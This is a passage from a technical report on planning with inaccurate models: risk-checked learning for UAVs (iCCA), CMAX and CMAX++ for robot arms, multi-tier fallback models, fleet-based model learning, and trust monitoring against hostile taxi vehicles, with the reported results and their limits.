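| iCCA with an adaptive model | 574 | 89% | 20% |

The shares of the optimum run from 0% for the worst possible score, −816, to 100% for the best, 749, which makes weak results look better than they are. Learning alone earned only 16 points but has a share of 53%. It did badly partly because the mission has more than 200 million combinations of state and action, and 100,000 steps can cover at most one in 2,000 of them.

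The adaptive version scored 106 points more than fixed-model iCCA. Geramifard and colleagues report that its lead over every other method was statistically significant, but that the difference between fixed-model iCCA and the bold planner was not. They attribute the improvement to the corrected model, which made the risk check more accurate and gave the learner a better plan to build on.

The adaptive version also crashed about 100 times as often as the cautious planner. The two would have scored the same if the penalty for each failure had been about 1,900 points instead of 800 and neither had changed its behaviour. An operator who cannot replace a lost aircraft would still choose the cautious planner.

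The paper notes that the 20% crash rate matches the risk limit, but the design does not guarantee this. Fixed-model iCCA had the same limit and a model that greatly overestimated the noise, yet its crash rate was 24%, compared with 0.2% for the cautious planner. The adaptive version also started with the cautious plan, but it switched to the bold plan when its noise estimate fell below 25%, and the bold plan by itself crashed in 26% of missions.

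Zhu and colleagues' 2026 results for language-model agents also support keeping a baseline and testing each departure from it.

### When the model has the wrong form

A single noise estimate is enough only if the noise is the same everywhere. Geramifard and colleagues describe a version of their grid where wind blows in only some cells. The cells beside the danger zone are calm, so the agent can safely pass close to it, but the model still has the same wind in every cell.

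Suppose the agent makes half its moves in windy cells, where 20% go wrong, and half in calm ones. The estimate settles at 10%, which is too low for the windy cells and too high for the calm ones. Suppose the learner then proposes a ten-step shortcut beside the danger zone, where one of the four neighbouring cells at each step is dangerous. According to the model, each step has a 2.5% risk and the whole shortcut a 22% risk. The risk check will usually reject the shortcut, although its true risk is zero.

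No single estimate is right for both kinds of cell, so more data doesn't help and can even make the problem worse. If the agent avoids the shortcut and spends nearly all its time in windy cells, the estimate rises toward 20% and the predicted risk of the shortcut rises toward 40%.

The paper proposes two remedies, and both take the final decision away from the risk check. One is to stop checking proposals in familiar states. The learner would eventually make every decision, and under certain conditions it would find the best policy. But a state counts as familiar when the team has often taken the *planner's* action there, which reveals little about other actions. For example, a UAV that had safely turned back with half a tank many times could then fly on without a risk check.

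The other remedy is to evaluate the learner's policy using data from past missions. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to missions in which the agent acted as the learner's policy would have, but it needs an impractical amount of data. If the recorded actions match the learner's policy 10% of the time at each of five decisions, only one mission in 100,000 matches it at all five.

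The paper suggests reducing the amount of data needed by joining pieces of different runs that pass through the same state. It also suggests control variates, a technique that starts with the model's average prediction and adds the average difference between recorded results and the model's predictions for the same runs. If the model's predictions are always 20 points too high, this correction removes the whole error. An inaccurate model can therefore be useful as long as its errors are consistent.

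Geramifard and colleagues did not test either remedy. A team that uses them can take good actions that the check would wrongly block, but it also loses protection when the check is right to block an action.

### Avoiding actions that went wrong before

A robot can also leave its model unchanged and avoid the actions that the model mispredicts. In *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them*, Vemula gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift an object its model treats as light. The object is heavy, so the motors reach their limits and the arm stops. If the robot replans with the same model, it gets the same motion and remains stuck.

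Vemula's method, CMAX, compares the result of each action with the model's prediction. If they differ, it heavily penalises taking that action in that state, then plans again. The robot doesn't need to know why the prediction was wrong. The method is useful when the model is a simulator that the robot cannot easily change, or when learning the true behaviour would take too many trials.

CMAX is guaranteed to reach the goal if actions have fixed results, the robot can reach the goal from every state, and there is always a path to the goal that avoids the actions already known to be mispredicted. With a finite number of states and actions, the robot can then encounter only a finite number of mispredictions, after which every step goes as planned.

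The last condition often fails when the robot repeats a task, because the list of actions to avoid keeps growing. CMAX can also reject a good action because its result differed slightly from the prediction. Suppose a robot can walk around a patch of ice in 10 steps, and its model predicts that crossing the ice takes 4. The robot slips while crossing and needs 6. Crossing is still the shorter route, but CMAX will choose the detour from then on.

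A later version, CMAX++, learns the true cost of each mispredicted action from experience and uses it in planning. In the example, it would learn that the ice takes 6 steps and keep using it. Learning these costs can waste time early on, so an adaptive version follows CMAX's route when that route's expected cost isn't much higher.

Vemula compared these methods with two others that learned corrections to the model and with Q-learning, which used no model. In the task, a robot arm repeatedly moved a heavy object that was modeled as light. All six methods succeeded in the first repetition. The CMAX++ results date from around 2021.

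| Method | Steps, repetition 1 | Success, repetition 5 | Success, repetition 20 | Steps, repetition 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 17.8 | 60% | 20% | 15.0 |
| CMAX++ | 17.0 | 100% | 100% | 10.8 |
| Adaptive CMAX++ | 17.8 | 100% | 100% | 10.6 |
| Model corrected by nearest neighbours | 40.6 | 100% | 100% | 12.4 |
| Model corrected by a neural network | 56.0 | 80% | 40% | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | 172.4 | 80% | 80% | 10.2 |

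The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from similar past cases, also kept a 100% success rate. Its main disadvantage was taking more than twice as many steps in the first repetition. Avoiding bad predictions therefore helped most at the start, before the robot had enough data to correct its model. The success rates are all multiples of 20%, so they may come from only a few runs per method.

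The guarantees for CMAX++ assume that the model is optimistic, meaning it never overestimates the lowest cost of reaching the goal. CMAX++ can correct only the mistakes that the robot encounters. If the model wrongly lists an open door as locked, the robot never tries the door and never discovers the error. The same problem affects the valley route from the start of the report, which a planner avoids because its model exaggerates the danger.

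### Falling back to a model with fewer assumptions

An agent that replans from an unexpected state, as FF-Replan does, keeps using the model that failed to predict that state. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, instead have the designer write several models in advance, each with its own goal. Their example is a robot that can walk or run in a corridor.

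| Model | What can happen | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Walking and running always work | Arrive undamaged |
| Intermediate | Both move the robot, but may scratch it | Arrive |
| Pessimistic | Walking may scratch the robot without moving it, and running may break it | Return to base for servicing |

The robot starts with the ideal model. If an event occurs that this model does not allow, the robot switches to the model that makes the most assumptions while still explaining the event. It switches to the intermediate model after a new scratch and to the pessimistic model after a failure to move. If the robot was already scratched at the start, it cannot detect another scratch, so it keeps the ideal model.

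The planner computes the policies for all the models together, and each policy must work from every state in which the robot might switch to it. The ideal model treats running as safe and faster than walking, but if the pessimistic model is true, running could break the robot and leave it unable to reach any of the three goals. The robot therefore never runs. Walking is slower, but it preserves the robot's fallback, so the robot can pursue the most ambitious goal until there is evidence against the ideal model.

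The method needs no probabilities, but the designer has to think of the possible failures. If an event contradicts even the pessimistic model, the robot has no plan for it. The switch also works in only one direction, so a single failed step on a loose tile sends the robot back to base even if the rest of the corridor is clear.

A fleet operator can trigger a similar switch from outside the car. For example, when Waymo tells its cars that an area has lost power, one message can change the whole fleet's assumptions, so each car does not have to infer the outage on its own.

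### Learning from a fleet's earlier missions

A robot may not encounter enough unexpected outcomes in one mission to correct its model, but a fleet can combine its records. Carreno, Ng and colleagues tested this in *Planning, Execution, and Adaptation for Multi-Robot Systems using Probabilistic and Temporal Planning* (2022), with two simulated ground robots and a UAV that inspect an offshore energy platform. Two tasks require a ground robot to turn a valve while the UAV records it.

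A central planner assigns the tasks and sets a timetable, using a model without random events. Before setting out, each robot practises its own tasks in a simulation and learns a policy for when its plan fails. If a robot's arm is damaged, for example, the policy determines whether the robot returns to base for repairs or does other tasks first. The central planner waits until every robot has finished or given up before it reassigns the remaining tasks, because replanning earlier would force robots to abandon work in progress.

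Carreno and colleagues compared two models for the practice runs. One was deterministic and contained no faults. The other was based on observations from earlier missions and contained every kind of fault, but many of its probabilities were far from the true ones.

| Event | True probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| The camera loses its calibration | 8% | 42% |
| The arm is damaged | 5% | 12% |
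| A robot with a damaged arm turns the valve | 20% | 74% |
| A robot with an uncalibrated camera completes an inspection | 20% | 69% |

The learned model still led to better results over 100 simulated missions:

| | Deterministic model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed before central replanning | 21 | 26 |
| Missions completed after central replanning | 55 | 72 |
| Goals still unfinished | 74 | 44 |

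A difference of five missions in 100 could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 17 is unlikely to be. The improvement likely came from letting the robots practise with damaged arms and uncalibrated cameras in the learned model, even though the model had the wrong probabilities for these faults. With the deterministic model, the robots first encountered the faults during the mission.

More accurate probabilities might have helped further. The learned model greatly overestimates how well a damaged arm works, which makes repairs look less worthwhile than they are. The robots did not update the model between the first attempt and replanning, because each robot gets at most 40 observations in a single mission. To estimate a 5% fault rate to within 2 percentage points, a fleet needs about 450 observations of the action that causes the fault.

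### When some robots do not follow the plan

The model can also be wrong about whether the team will carry out the plan. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, August 2026) studies a simulated taxi fleet in which some vehicles are hostile. A hostile vehicle falsely reports that it is close to a waiting passenger, so the planner assigns it the ride, but it never picks the passenger up.

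The fleet has a simple base policy that matches vehicles to passengers and revises the matches as new requests arrive. A second planner tries to improve on the base policy through policy rollout. It uses the base policy for the later decisions in each simulation, then chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost.

In theory, rollout does at least as well as the base policy because the base policy's action is one of the options. As with the earlier bound on plan loss, this can fail if the model underestimates the cost of the chosen action or overestimates the cost of the base policy's action. In the model, every vehicle follows its instructions. If a hostile vehicle completes a simulated ride every ten minutes, a 30-minute simulation includes three rides that never happen, so the model can greatly underestimate the chosen action's cost and rollout may do worse than the base policy. Francos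 and colleagues add that even with no hostile vehicles, the theory applies only approximately because the simulations are short and use sampled demand.

Their remedy is to monitor each vehicle and stop planning with those that seem hostile. The monitor uses two kinds of evidence. One is a comparison of the reported position with an independent source. The other is the vehicle's record, in which each pickup earns a credit and each failure a penalty of equal weight. A vehicle's trust score is

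(1 + 0.25 × pickups) / (2 + 0.25 × (pickups + penalties))

The score starts at 0.5, and the monitor removes a vehicle when its score falls to 0.1 with sufficient confidence. A vehicle that never picks anyone up reaches that threshold after 32 penalties. It can leave many passengers waiting before then, although the position check may detect it sooner. A vehicle could also avoid removal based on its score by earning slightly more than one credit for every nine penalties, which would keep the score above 0.1. Francos and colleagues leave such partly cooperative attackers to future work.

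The simulations used real taxi demand from central San Francisco, a road network with 1,026 intersections, and usually 35 honest vehicles. Each covered two days, and the results are averages over 100 random sets of requests. Under the base policy without monitoring, a single hostile vehicle made the system unstable. However, the cost function includes every ride cancelled so far, so even a low, steady rate of cancellations counts as instability.

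With monitoring, the number of hostile vehicles fell over time and the backlog of waiting passengers shrank. Using both kinds of evidence gave lower costs than using either alone. Rollout did not always recover its advantage, partly because passengers had cancelled while the hostile vehicles were still active. With 10-minute simulations, the system could remain unstable even with monitoring, but with 20-minute simulations it was stable. With 49 honest vehicles, one hostile vehicle and 30-minute simulations, rollout had lower costs than the monitored base policy. The extra vehicles helped clear the backlog that had built up before detection.

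These results may be better than a real fleet could achieve. The simulated monitor compared reported positions with the vehicles' true positions, whereas a real one would need a second source of position data that the attacker could not falsify. Breakdowns and traffic jams can also look like hostile behaviour. Removal is permanent, so each mistaken removal leaves the fleet with less capacity.

### Correcting errors or preparing for them

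Correcting errors during a mission can sacrifice much less performance than preparing for the worst case. Suppose a UAV patrols close to its base with 1,000 units of fuel and has 100 legs to fly. Each leg uses the same unknown amount of fuel, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 9 to 11 units. A plan fixed in advance has to stop after 90 legs in case each leg uses 11 units. A UAV that measures its fuel use as it flies can complete about 97 legs on average, because it stops early only when it has to.

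This works because the UAV can detect the error on every leg and still return safely. If the patrol took it far from the base and fuel use doubled on the way back, the UAV would detect the error too late, so it would need a fuel reserve from the start.

Rare failures are hard to learn about, even for a fleet that can survive them. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 flights, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 flights will include no cases. A fleet collects data faster than one aircraft and can continue after losses that would end a single UAV's mission. But those losses are still harmful, so an operator who can predict a fault from engineering knowledge should not wait for it to appear in the flight records.

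A team can combine the two approaches by starting with a cautious plan and relaxing it as data comes in. In the patrol example, the UAV could begin with the full range of 9 to 11 units of fuel per leg and narrow it after each measurement. Geramifard and colleagues report that Bertuccelli and colleagues (2012) extended robust MDPs in this way, but note that the method only estimates parameters. It can therefore narrow the range for a fuel burn rate but cannot add wind to a model that has no term for it.
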